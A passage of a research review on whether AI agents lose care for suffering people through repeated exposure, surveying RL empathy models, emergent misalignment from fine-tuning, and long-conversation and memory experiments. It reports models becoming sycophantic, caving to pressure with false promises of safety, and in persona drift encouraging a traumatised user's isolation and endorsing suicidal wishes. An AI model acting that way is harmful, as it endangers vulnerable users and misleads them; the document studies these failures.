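An episode is one play of the game, and n is roughly the number of times the agent has been in a similar situation during the current episode. The agent estimates n from a memory that starts each episode empty. The factor α covers the agent's whole lifetime:

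α = 1 + (e − μ) / σ

Here e is the predictor's error from the method above, and μ and σ are the running average and standard deviation of that error. The rest of the first formula keeps the lifetime factor between 1 and 5.

Suppose the agent enters a room for the first time ever and the error is three standard deviations above average, so α and the bonus are both 4. By the 25th visit in the same episode, 1/√n has dropped to 0.2 and the bonus to 0.8, if we ignore the slow change in α. Many episodes later, the error for this room is average and α is 1.

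| | First visit of an episode | 25th visit of the same episode |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the agent's life (α = 4) | 4 | 0.8 |
| After many episodes (α = 1) | 1 | 0.2 |

Starting a new episode raises the older agent's bonus from 0.2 to 1, but not to the original 4, because the rest of the drop is due to changes in the predictor's weights. To bring back the original bonus, an operator would have to restore those weights and the running averages. This agent actually has a fast store and a slow one, like the invented f and w in the earlier worked example.

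This bonus also has a minimum, which the example lacked. The lifetime factor can't drop below 1, so even the most familiar room earns the agent some bonus at the start of each episode. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues wanted a minimum because agents with other bonuses had no incentive to return to a place once its novelty was gone, even if there was more to learn there. A designer could set a similar minimum for an agent's response to suffering, so that the response adapted during a shift without wearing away over a career.

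An agent no longer needs to be curious about its surroundings once it knows them, but its care shouldn't fade with repetition, because the thousandth bereaved caller needs help as much as the first. Fading curiosity could still damage care in a support agent that used a novelty bonus to choose which messages to open. Even if its reward for helping were intact, the agent would have little reason to open a widower's message that resembled many it had already seen.

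### Agents that gain when another agent recovers

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave agents a reason to help by tying one agent's bodily state to another's. In their simplest environment, two agents each have high or low energy. The Possessor controls the food and can eat it or pass it to the Partner, who can only wait. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

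The Possessor earns a reward when its drive D falls. D measures how far the agent is from the state it prefers, and is about 3 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy. In the coupled version, half of the Partner's drive is added to the Possessor's own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Feeding a hungry Partner therefore lowers D by about 1.5. Without the coupling, it lowers D by nothing.

Possessors with coupling learned to share, but those that could only see the Partner's energy did not. In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food to a trapped Partner and work out how hungry it was from an outward expression. The pair survived an average of 356 steps when the Possessor could read the expression but had no coupling, and 2,625 steps when it also had coupling.

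The design leaves little room for care to wear off. The 0.5 never changes, so passing food earns as much the thousandth time as the first. The Partner's hunger also enters the Possessor's drive whether or not the Possessor attends to it, so the learned avoidance that Byrnes describes can't begin. If the food stopped reaching the Partner, though, passing it would earn nothing, and a Possessor that was still learning would probably go back to eating the food itself. Yoshida and Man did not test this. Help kept working throughout, and even in the best set-up of the harder version, pairs survived for only about 2,800 steps on average.

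Helping can also stop while the coupling stays intact. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a hand-designed agent that plans ahead but doesn't learn, which made it possible to disable one part at a time. Helping ended when Sanyal cut the coupling or fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. It continued after a sham operation that left the coupling alone. When living and moving used little energy, the agent carried food to its partner at every coupling strength from 0.25 to 1. When they used more energy, the agent didn't help at any of those strengths. Someone who watched only its behaviour might conclude that it no longer cared, when its circumstances had changed. A support agent that helps less as its queue grows could give the same false impression.

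### Shared pain and the reward for ending it

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences builds models in which an agent's empathy develops from its own pain. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes the first of these. An agent bumped into a dangerous object, and the collision made its movements go wrong, which set off its pain neurons and turned it red. The agent could see its own colour, and after 100 rounds, the sight of red alone set off its pain neurons. When a second agent turned red, the first learned by trial and error to press a switch that let the second escape.

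In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents would help when doing so usually lost them points. An agent lost 1 point for every step and earned 10 for reaching its own goal, and most rescues required a detour. The researchers set the level of empathy with fixed connections that damped the pain neurons. By the end of 2,000 training episodes, an agent with a 95% empathy level was helping in every episode, one at 45% in three to six episodes out of ten, and one at 10% in none.

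The most empathic agent kept learning as it repeatedly encountered another's distress, and its helping did not decline. This is evidence against the idea that exposure alone must reduce helping in any agent that learns. But the agent's rescues reliably ended the distress, and its empathy level was fixed.

One part of the reward does adapt. Shared pain suppresses the agent's dopamine neurons, and the reward depends on the difference between their activity S and a running prediction P:

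reward = 30 × (S − P)

new P = P + 0.2 × (S − P)

Suppose S is 0 when the other agent is well and −1 when it is in distress, and P starts at 0. If the distress continues unchanged, these equations give a reward of −30 on the first step, −24 on the second and about −4 on the tenth. The penalty shrinks although the distress hasn't eased, which looks like habituation. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

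As the penalty for distress shrinks, the incentive to relieve it grows. The agent receives +6 if the distress ends after one step and about +27 if it ends after ten, because by then it has come to expect distress and the relief is a bigger surprise. Such an agent could get used to the widower's grief and have more reason than before to relieve it. But if nothing it tried made any difference, the penalty for his distress would fade towards zero while every attempt still lost it points, and the agent would probably learn to stop trying.

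Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this with a partner that sometimes faked distress. In ten trials of 100 steps each, the agent carried out 124 genuine rescues and 63 pointless ones, and it reached its own goal in only four trials. The agent kept helping over many encounters, but a rescue seems to have ended the display of distress even when the distress was fake, so the agent had no sign that its help was failing. The totals also don't show whether it helped less towards the end of a trial. The pointless rescues stopped when the researchers had the agent check whether its partner was really in danger. An operator who saw a support agent help less often for this reason might wrongly conclude that it cared less.

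A high rescue rate can also mislead, because an agent may rescue someone for reasons other than empathy. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents that could free a trapped person by smashing a vat. An empathy term, which drew on the agent's own experience of being trapped, produced rescue rates above 99% late in training in all four layouts with a trapped person. An agent without the term rescued the person at most 3.5% of the time in three of those layouts, but 98.7% of the time in the fourth, because the vat was in its way.

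Other designs deliberately let experience change how generous an agent is. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024), agents give gifts according to the relationships they have learned, so that others can't exploit them. This is sensible among equals, but in a support service, where callers receive help and have nothing to give back, the same rule could teach an agent to give them less.

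It would be easy to test directly whether failed attempts to help make an agent stop sharing. Researchers could take one of Yoshida and Man's trained Possessors, leave its learning switched on and make four out of five meals vanish on the way to the Partner for 100,000 steps. A second copy would have a Partner that received every meal but used energy faster, so that it went hungry just as often. If only the first copy stopped sharing, the cause would be its failure to help. If both stopped, repeated exposure to hunger would be a better explanation. Researchers could then let the food arrive again to see whether the first copy ever found out that helping worked.

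### Narrow training can change a language model's character

A language model gets its caring behaviour from training on text, and further training, called fine-tuning, can alter it. The change may reach well beyond the subject of the new text. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

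*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty in the original model. The rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. Because the original model's pattern still worked after fine-tuning, the training can't have erased everything that supported the earlier behaviour. If a decline in care were like this, an operator might reverse part of it without restoring the old weights.

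Many models barely show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and mainly in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. That is hard to reconcile with the large effect in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Differences in training data or scoring may explain the discrepancy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

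In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models mastered their task first and became misaligned later, and this timing matters most for repeated exposure. Stopping the training early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. An agent that trained every night on the day's calls would have no such stopping point. It might learn the job within weeks and then train on near-identical conversations for years. However, the experiments on emergent misalignment used data that contained bad behaviour, and training on good replies might do no harm, however often the agent repeats it.

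The same training can also affect models differently. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer might be able to use this to predict which kinds of caller an update would put most at risk.

Researchers have not settled why the effects of narrow training spread to other behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes three lines of research. In one, fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. In another, the model picks up the intent implied by the data. The third looks for the cause in the training process itself. If the persona explanation is right, a support agent trained on its own curt replies might become more like the burnt-out nurses in its original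 training text. It could then be indifferent to people whose problems had nothing to do with grief.

### Training on difficult conversations

Fine-tuning usually teaches a chat model to produce the replies in the data, with the user's messages serving only as context. The effect of training on many messages about suffering therefore depends largely on the replies paired with them.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment fairly close to training on distress. The researchers generated conversations in which disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, and fine-tuned models on them. These models produced harmful output less often than models trained on ordinary empathetic conversations, and were harder to trick into it. Being disagreeable isn't the same as being in distress, although a distressed person may also be disagreeable.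 The researchers also compared different kinds of conversation rather than different amounts, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a thousand such conversations would have effects that training on a hundred would not.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations to make them warmer. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Such a model might write the widower a gentler message but give him the wrong closing time for the bereavement line.

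Users may also see a loss of care where there is none. People complained that newer GPT models had lost their empathy, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three generations and found no detectable difference in their empathy scores. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but worse at staying quiet when they should.

### Separating exposure from interference and disuse

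Care can also decline because a model learns something unrelated. New training adjusts many of the weights that older behaviour depends on, and if it changes them enough, the older behaviour is lost. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and here it counts as interference. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which training on a series of new tasks eroded models' safety behaviour as well as their general ability. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) explains that even fine-tuning on harmless data can disturb the weights that safe behaviour relies on. The drop described earlier in compassion towards animals after training on general helpfulness examples is probably interference too.

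*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which models lost more safety when they learned a task after their safety training than when they learned it before. A deployed agent is always in the worse position, since it learns on the job after its developers have trained it to care. The usual methods against forgetting may not help much. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that they mostly aim to preserve performance on tasks, so a support agent could remain just as good at closing cases while caring less about the people in them.

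Disuse is a less likely cause. A person may lose a habit by not practising it, but only training changes the weights of an ordinary neural network. If a support agent went a year without a distressed caller and then treated one coldly, the more likely cause would be something it had learned during that year. Disuse might matter in a brain-like agent if its designers let unused connections weaken.

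Comparing an agent that answers distressed people with one that answers messages about lost parcels, as suggested earlier, is a start, but it can't separate all these causes. If the agent that handled distress got worse, the reason might be the suffering it met or the curt replies it trained on. A better experiment would use five copies of one agent. Two would train on messages from people in distress, one with good replies and the other with curt ones. Two more would train on equally repetitive messages about parcels, again with good or curt replies, and the fifth would sit idle. Each cause predicts a different pattern in how the copies later treat someone in distress:

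| Cause of decline | Distress, good replies | Distress, curt replies | Parcels, good replies | Parcels, curt replies | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to suffering | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Training on curt replies | Holds | Falls | Holds | Falls | Holds |
| Interference | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Disuse | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The copy trained on distress with good replies is the crucial test of care habituation. If it gets worse while the copies trained on parcels hold steady, bad examples and interference can't easily explain the decline. Several causes could operate together, and then the size of each drop would matter more than whether it occurs. The researchers should also test general ability, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does alongside its matched harmless training sets, because a copy that has become worse at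 everything hasn't lost care in particular.

To measure care before and after, they could adapt a test from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In that test, Claude Opus 4.8 is told that about 12 minutes of its session remain and that its own work will take nearly all of them. It then receives a message from another AI agent, written at one of five levels of distress. The model can reply or keep working, and its first action counts as its decision. For the support agent, the messages would have to come from people. The levels of distress would also need to be further apart, since an independent rater scored the five versions only 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

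One round of testing would not be enough for an agent that keeps learning during use, as some products already do. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model. An agent that passes a test on Monday may have different weights by Friday, so its operator would have to keep repeating the test.

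## Experiments on language models within one conversation

A language model with frozen weights can still behave differently at the end of a long conversation than at the start, because its context grows with every message and reply. If the support agent handled a night's messages in one session, its context might hold hundreds of accounts of grief by the time the widower wrote. Whether those accounts could make it care less depends partly on how much a model can learn from context alone.

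### What a model can learn without changing its weights

A language model can often do an unfamiliar task correctly after seeing a few examples of it. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights stay fixed, so whatever the model learns must be in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text.

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed how activations could imitate a few steps of training. Suppose the context pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, then asks what goes with 4. The rule is to multiply by 3, so the answer is 12. An ordinary learner might predict wx for an input x, start with a weight w of 0 and take small steps that reduce its error on the examples:

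new w = w + 0.1 × Σ (y − wx)x

The sum runs over the examples, where y is the correct answer for x. The first step moves w to 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the learner predicts 6 for the input 4. A simplified transformer layer can get the same 6 straight from the examples, without changing any weight:

0.1 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 6

The layer multiplies each example's answer by the example's input and the new input, then adds up the results. This is a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a transformer use earlier text. A second layer can imitate a second step and get 9, and a third can get 10.5. When the researchers trained small transformers on problems like this, the models' predictions closely matched those of the step-by-step learner. The problems were simple and numerical, so the work shows that transformers can learn this way but doesn't show whether commercial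 chatbots do.

Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few such steps, but doubts they can imitate millions. He imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a game-playing agent as the agent improves from beginner to expert, then freezing the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the agent's progress, the transformer would have to run a different learning algorithm, with its own network and update rules, using only its activations. Byrnes thinks this is impractical, even if the model can write out long reasoning. He thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of study, but not the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

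Some evidence supports the other side. In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other agents learning by trial and error, a method they called algorithm distillation. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved at new tasks over many attempts, using only the record of those attempts in its context. Byrnes hesitates to take this result at face value, and the new tasks were similar to the ones in training.

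Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, gave frozen models several tasks in sequence and tested what they retained. The tasks used Markov chains, sequences in which the next item depends only on the current one. Some models, like people, retained more when practice was spread out, and retention was best at a certain spacing. Models with a fading memory, such as MAMBA and RWKV, had the most human-like pattern of retention, although transformers retained more. The researchers did not test exposure to suffering, but if it worked the same way, fifty distressed messages scattered through a session might affect the agent more than fifty in a row.

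The dispute is about learning that takes months or years, but a loss of care might take very little learning. In the earlier worked example, the average agent's estimate of the value of attending turned negative after eight updates. A model might not even have to learn anything new, because its training text describes both fresh and burnt-out nurses, and a long run of grief in the context might be enough to change which of them it imitates. So even if Byrnes's argument is right, it doesn't rule out a decline within one conversation.

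### Empathy over ten turns

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested three OpenAI models in distressing conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each model went through every script five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures.

Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. These averages don't show whether empathy declined during a conversation. The scripts had four phases (disclosure, pressure, deepening attachment and resolution), and empathy stayed flat across them. The study reports empathy by phase rather than by turn, so a brief dip could have gone unnoticed. A large, steady fall would have shown up, because scores near 9 leave room to drop.

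This is evidence against a rapid decline in expressed empathy, though only over ten messages from one person. It is weaker evidence about care. The study did not check the scores against human ratings, and earlier research found that apologetic wording can sway this kind of automated judge. A model that repeated sympathetic phrases might keep its empathy score while doing less to help.

Scores for recognising a crisis changed much more from turn to turn:

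| Script and moment | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely retiree, turn 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Lonely retiree, turn 8 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Job loss, turn 8 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Suicidal thoughts, turn 1 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-harm at 17, turns 2–3 | 3.6 | At least 7.8 |

GPT-4o's fall from 10 to 4 with the retiree could reflect a loss of alertness, but the test also became harder. At turn 1 there was no crisis to recognise, so a high score was easy to get. By turn 8, the retiree was showing ambiguous signs of distress and of dependence on the model, and GPT-4o may have been bad at recognising such signs from the start. GPT-5-mini's high score shows that a model could pick up the signs, but not whether GPT-4o would have done better after a shorter conversation.

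The self-harm script is some evidence against wear, because GPT-4o did worst near the beginning. In the script about suicidal thoughts, it caught up only around turns 9 and 10, after the user had made the danger completely explicit. Noticing suffering is part of care, and GPT-4o failed to do so in both scripts, but these failures depended at least partly on how clear the signs were. The scores don't show that exposure caused them.

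### Promises under pressure

Models can also become too reassuring. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients, who talked with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. Each conversation ended as soon as a model crossed a predefined line, for example by promising the patient would definitely be fine or agreeing to act as a therapist.

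In one condition, the patients followed a fixed path from everyday worries to more serious demands. The models crossed a line in 87.3% of these conversations, at turn 9.21 on average. In the other condition, the patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. The rate was almost the same, at 88%, but the models crossed a line sooner, at turn 4.64 on average. In both conditions, about half of the breaches were promises of certainty or safety.

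Cheng and colleagues describe this as wear on the models' boundaries. But a late first breach doesn't prove wear, because it can also happen when the risk is the same at every turn. With a constant risk, a breach rate of 87% over 20 turns would imply a risk of about 10% per turn, and the average first breach would come at about turn 7. On the fixed path, first breaches came later than that, so the risk must have risen as the demands grew. With adaptive patients they came earlier, so the risk was higher at first than later. If the length of the conversation were enough to wear the models down, the risk should have risen in both conditions. However, the most easily swayed models may have failed early, leaving sturdier ones in the later turns, which would hide some wear.

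The change is best described as growing compliance. For example, a model might eventually tell an anxious man that he will be all right because he keeps asking. That can harm him, because repeated reassurance may make it harder for him to tolerate uncertainty. But the model hasn't become indifferent to him, and from its tone alone it may seem to care more.

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison by simulating 2,980 conversations with users who often defended bad behaviour, such as theft. Half of the conversations followed a planned emotional escalation over six turns. In the other half, the same simulated users talked to the same models without the plan, and their emotions stayed fairly level. Escalation raised the share of conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o, and from 79% to 91% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.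 Weaker models broke down in over 90% of conversations with or without the planned escalation.

This comparison makes it less likely that length explains the difference. But the escalating users became angry and contemptuous, and many of them weren't suffering. Across all the models, failures of moral guidance increased, as did failures to combine guidance with empathy. For example, a model might agree with a user that breaking one vase hardly matters. Other models repeated the same refusal while the user grew angrier, which could look like indifference. Deng and colleagues didn't introduce a new person in need after these conversations, so the result doesn't show whether either fault would carry over.

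### Repeating the same comfort

Language models are formulaic from their first reply, whereas a human carer who says the same thing to everyone may have stopped listening. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, identified ten tactics for showing empathy, such as validating feelings, paraphrasing and giving advice. They compared single replies from models and humans to people seeking support online. One template, a set order of tactics, matched between 83% and 90% of the models' replies, depending on the version of the template. Human replies were more varied. In the study that collected ratings, people still found the models' replies more empathic, rating them 4.14 to 4.20 on average, compared with 3.71 for human replies.

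If the agent's thousandth reply to a bereaved person sounds like a template, the first probably did too, so repeated exposure to grief isn't needed to explain it.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, extended this work to 322 real conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. When a model used a tactic in one reply, it repeated it in the next reply 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for people supporting each other in 50 other conversations. Length could explain some of the gap, since the human replies averaged only 21 words and had less room for several tactics. The measure compares only neighbouring replies, so it doesn't show whether the models became more repetitive as conversations went on.

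A model can score higher on empathy while repeating itself more. Zhan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for supportive replies. Its empathy score rose from 3.75 to 4.62 out of 5, while its rate of repeating tactics rose from 57% to 67%. A separately trained copy that was also rewarded for changing tactics between replies scored 4.67, with a repetition rate of 42%. Repetition is therefore a matter of style unless the help also gets worse. But users were less willing to talk again when a model repeated its tactics more.

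Zhan and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which perceived empathy fell over the course of a conversation. This could be care habituation in the model, or the person reading the replies may have habituated. Someone who hears "that sounds really hard" for the fifth time may stop believing it, even if the fifth reply is as good as the first. To check, researchers could show the early and late replies to new readers in random order, with just enough of the conversation to make sense of them.

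### Anxiety scores after a traumatic story

In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire designed for people, scored from 20 to 80. The model scored about 31 with nothing upsetting in its context and about 68 after a traumatic story, such as an account of an accident or an ambush. When the researchers added relaxation exercises after the story, the score dropped to about 44.

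The incomplete recovery makes sense, because the story was still in the context alongside the relaxation text. A fresh conversation would remove both.

The model gave more anxious answers, but the score doesn't measure whether it would help someone, so a higher score isn't a decline in care. The score also doesn't show that the model felt anxious, because anxious answers are a natural continuation of a frightening text. The story strengthened a response, whereas habituation would weaken it. To look for habituation, researchers could present ten different traumatic stories one after another and see whether each raises the score less than the one before. They would also need to follow the stories with someone who needed help, because how models describe themselves differs from what they choose.

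### Drift away from the assistant

Developers train a language model to write as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) keep to this character. They recorded each model's average activations while it played up to 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average for these characters from the average for the normal assistant. Researchers can use the resulting direction, the "assistant axis", to score how assistant-like a reply is.

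Other AI models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models being tested stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened whichever AI played the user.

The coding conversations show that a growing context isn't enough to cause the drift. But emotional conversations differ from coding ones in the user's latest message as well as in their history. A statistical model based only on that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. So a reply's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, and a single disclosure of grief might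 also move a model away from the assistant end of the axis at the start of a conversation.

In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in illegal information and was answering unethical questions. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. The broker role was still in the context, but the newer text had weakened its influence. If distress affected the support agent in a similar way, a few routine questions might restore its usual behaviour without a reset.

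Some of the drift was dangerous. In one simulated conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be there forever, encouraged the withdrawal and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These were failures of care by the definition used here, because the models didn't recognise the danger or act to reduce it. But the replies became warmer and more intimate as they got worse, and the models went along with the users, so growing compliance describes the change better than numbness does.

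Lu and colleagues could reduce the drift without clearing the conversation or changing any weights. They set a minimum position on the axis and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis with its length set to 1, and τ is the minimum position allowed on the axis. The product h·v gives the current position. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 along the axis and changes nothing else. If the position is 7, the activations stay the same. With this limit applied at several layers, Qwen and Llama pointed the distressed users towards other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress.

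On a separate set of prompts designed to draw out harmful characters, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence. However, the axis measures how assistant-like a model is, not how much it cares. An agent could stay in the assistant's range and still give the widower only two polite sentences and a link.

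A long conversation can also weaken an agent's care by reducing the influence of its instructions. Lu and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from a character set in the opening instructions within a few turns, because their attention to those instructions declined as the conversation grew. If the support agent was caring mainly because its instructions told it to be, a long night of messages about parcels might weaken its care as much as a long night of messages about death.

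### Whether models are immune to fatigue

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, argue that language models can understand distress without being worn out by it, and so can offer consistent support without the risk of "emotional fatigue". They base this on psychological tests of 11 models. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on a test of understanding emotions, while the best human group scored 0.72. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, it scored 14, compared with about 45 for psychology students.

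This argument has some merit, because in Byrnes's theory people look away from suffering when sharing it is unpleasant, and a model that shares nothing would lack that motive. But the questionnaire records only what a model writes about itself, and the model's developers may have trained it not to claim feelings. A model could also do less for other reasons, such as inferring from earlier messages that people rarely need more, or copying its own brief replies.

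The experiments can't settle the question, because Williams and Rosman ran each test in a new chat to stop one test from influencing the next. That was a sensible way to measure ability, but it removed the repeated exposure that might cause fatigue. Their results fit the expectation that a frozen model starts each new chat in the same condition, but they don't show how a model would respond to the thousandth message in a single chat.

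### Neutral conversations and the same new sufferer

None of these experiments included the control suggested earlier, a copy that answers messages about lost parcels instead of distress. To test for care habituation within a conversation, researchers would give the exposed copy and the control copy equally long series of messages in a single session, then send both the same message from someone new, such as the widower. A third copy would receive only his message.

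The test needs a new person because, in most of the experiments described here, one user's situation kept changing, so later replies can't be compared fairly with earlier ones. Even when a user repeats the same request, the fifth may deserve a different reply from the first. Having a new sufferer send an identical message makes the comparison fair, as long as the setup makes clear that the earlier messages came from other people.

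Besides judging the help he gets, researchers could have him ask the model to agree that he needn't tell anyone how he feels, which would reveal growing compliance. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | After parcel messages | After messages about suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Less help | Less help |
| Decline in care from exposure | Full help | Less help |
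| Change of style | Full help, usual wording | Full help, different wording |
| Growing compliance | Resists his request | Agrees to his request |

The distressed people might also push harder than the parcel customers. To separate the effects of suffering and pressure, another copy could deal with customers who demand promises that their parcels will arrive. If this copy then gave in to the widower as readily as the copy that had dealt with distressed people, the cause would be pressure rather than exposure to suffering.

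Lu and colleagues already have much of the material. Researchers could end each of their coding and emotional conversations with the same message from a new person. Each emotional conversation contains only one sufferer, so researchers would have to join several to imitate a night on the support service. Current models also need testing, because many of the models in these experiments are old or small.

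The test would need many runs, since replies vary by chance. Suppose a fresh model gives full help 90% of the time and an exposed one 80%. Researchers would need about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five runs per script, as in the study of the three OpenAI models, they could easily miss it.

If the exposed copy did give less help, researchers could edit its transcript to find out why. They could replace the model's earlier replies with better ones and leave the distressed messages in place. If full help returned, the model had been copying its less helpful replies. Researchers could instead keep the replies and turn the distressed messages into complaints about parcels, editing the replies only where they no longer made sense. If full help returned then, the accounts of suffering had contributed to the drop.

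Finally, they could delete everything before the widower's message. If the support agent still gave him less help than the fresh copy did, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the system, such as in its saved notes.

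## Experiments on language-model agents with persistent memory

An agent with saved notes can act on what happened in earlier sessions even when it starts a new one with an empty context. Several teams have tested how such notes change an agent's behavior. Most measured caution, obedience or the choice of software settings, and only one experiment comes close to measuring care.

### How a note can harden

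*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the loop that most memory systems for language-model agents run. When a message arrives, the system searches a store for related notes and shows them to the model along with the message. The model then writes new notes, such as facts, corrections or a session summary. These go into the store and come back in later searches, so the model writes new notes partly from earlier ones. In one run, 2,795 turns of conversation led to 967 notes in the model's own words.

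An invented case shows how this loop could reduce care without changing any weights. Ruth, whose husband has just died, writes to the support service four times in March. She says each time that it is urgent, and each time the agent asks whether she is safe and learns that she is. Its notes might develop like this:

1. "Ruth wrote at 2 a.m. on 3 March and said it was urgent. She was safe and wanted the bereavement line's number."
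2. "Ruth has written four times. She said it was urgent each time and was safe each time."
3. "This caller always says it is urgent."
4. "Bereaved callers often say it is urgent when it isn't."

When Ruth writes again, the agent reads in its note that she always says it is urgent, so it skips the question about safety and sends the number. She doesn't answer, and the agent records that the number was enough. That record looks like further support for the note, although the agent never found out how she was. Once the note covers bereaved callers in general, the agent treats the widower the same way the first time he writes.

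Each summary also discards the details needed to check it. If each message carried a 10% chance of real danger, Ruth would still have a 66% chance of being safe four times in a row, so four safe nights are a poor reason to stop asking. An agent can work this out from "four times" but not from "always", which could be based on four messages or four hundred.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this kind of distortion semantic drift. They point out that an error in a fixed collection of documents affects one search at a time, whereas an agent that rewrites its own memory can build on the error. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't show how often this happens. One safeguard they discuss, from Huang and colleagues, lets unused notes fade:

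relevance = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the note, η sets how long notes last and κ sets the shape of the decline. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, a note unused for 90 days keeps 5% of its relevance, and the system can drop it. This fading resembles the way a habituated response recovers with rest. But t returns to zero at every retrieval, so a note that the agent uses every night never falls below about 97%. Notes about the most common kind of suffering would therefore fade last, because the agent would retrieve them most often.

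### Notes that change unrelated decisions

A note can influence an agent even if it contains no instruction. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models 105 professional tasks that involved choosing settings for a software tool, such as how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before merging it. Each model did every task under three conditions: with no memory, with neutral notes about the user's private life, and with notes that showed a private trait such as impatience or thrift. For example, a note might mention that the user skims novels, which has no bearing on how thoroughly to check a catalogue.

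The researchers counted how many critical settings moved from the no-memory choice towards a worse one. They tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, neutral notes worsened 5% to 12% of the settings and biased notes worsened 38% to 83%. The gap between the two ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points. Because the neutral notes had little effect, the content of the biased notes must have caused most of the change.

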